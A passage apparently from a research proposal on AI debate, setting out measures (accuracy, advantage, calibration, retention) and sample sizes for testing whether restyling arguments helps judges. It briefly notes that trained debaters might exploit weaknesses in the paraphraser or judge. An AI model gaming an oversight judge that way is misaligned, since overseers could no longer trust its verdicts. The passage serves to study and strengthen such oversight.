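Accuracy, the share of verdicts that favour the correct answer, is the main outcome, but it doesn't reflect changes that leave the winner the same.

The advantage of the correct side reflects those smaller changes. If *p* is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, the advantage is the average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A judge that assigns 55% to the correct answer in every debate is always right, but the advantage is 0.10. If rewriting raises the 55% to 80%, accuracy stays the same and the advantage rises to 0.60.

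Researchers should also measure judges' calibration, because plain, orderly prose could make judges overconfident even as it makes them more accurate. The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has a Brier score of 0.1875. One that is right 80% of the time but always reports 97% confidence scores 0.1889, which is slightly worse. If training uses the judge's probabilities as rewards, that overconfidence would affect what the debaters learn.

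Retention would measure how much the judge still responds to the strength of the arguments after restyling. For example, researchers could write a strong and a weak version of the same argument about a drug trial. If the judge gives the debater's side 70% after the strong version and 50% after the weak one, the gap is 20 points. If the gap shrinks to 14 points after both versions are restyled, retention is 14/20, or 0.7, and the paraphraser has hidden some of the difference between a good argument and a poor one.

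Asking judges to rate the arguments would be a poor substitute for these measures, because quality ratings can conflict with verdicts, as they did in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues.

### How many verdicts the experiment needs

A useful target is to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of verdicts in each arm is:

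*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The two conditions would need about 2,180 verdicts in total. Using the same debates in both conditions can greatly reduce this number, because the comparison then depends only on the debates where one version leads to a correct verdict and the other doesn't. The last column of the table assumes that this happens in 15% of debates and the judge gives one verdict on each version.

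| Accuracy after rewriting, up from 75% | Verdicts per arm with different debates | Debates needed if the judge reads both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 77.5% | 4,540 | 1,880 |
| 80% | 1,090 | 470 |
| 85% | 250 | 115 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires an experiment about four times as large. If the 369 people in the detective-story study had been split between original and restyled debates, the experiment could have reliably detected only a rise of about 11 points or more. The estimated effect of jargon is smaller than that, so a null result from a study of that size would be weak evidence that rewriting doesn't work.

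Additional verdicts on the same debate add less information than verdicts on new debates, because people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. If five people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of verdicts rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,960 per arm, collected on 392 debates.

The experiments with trained debaters also need several training runs. A thousand debates from one run can give a precise estimate for those debaters, but debaters from another run might find a different weakness in the paraphraser. Five runs with 200 debates each would therefore be more informative than one run with 1,000.
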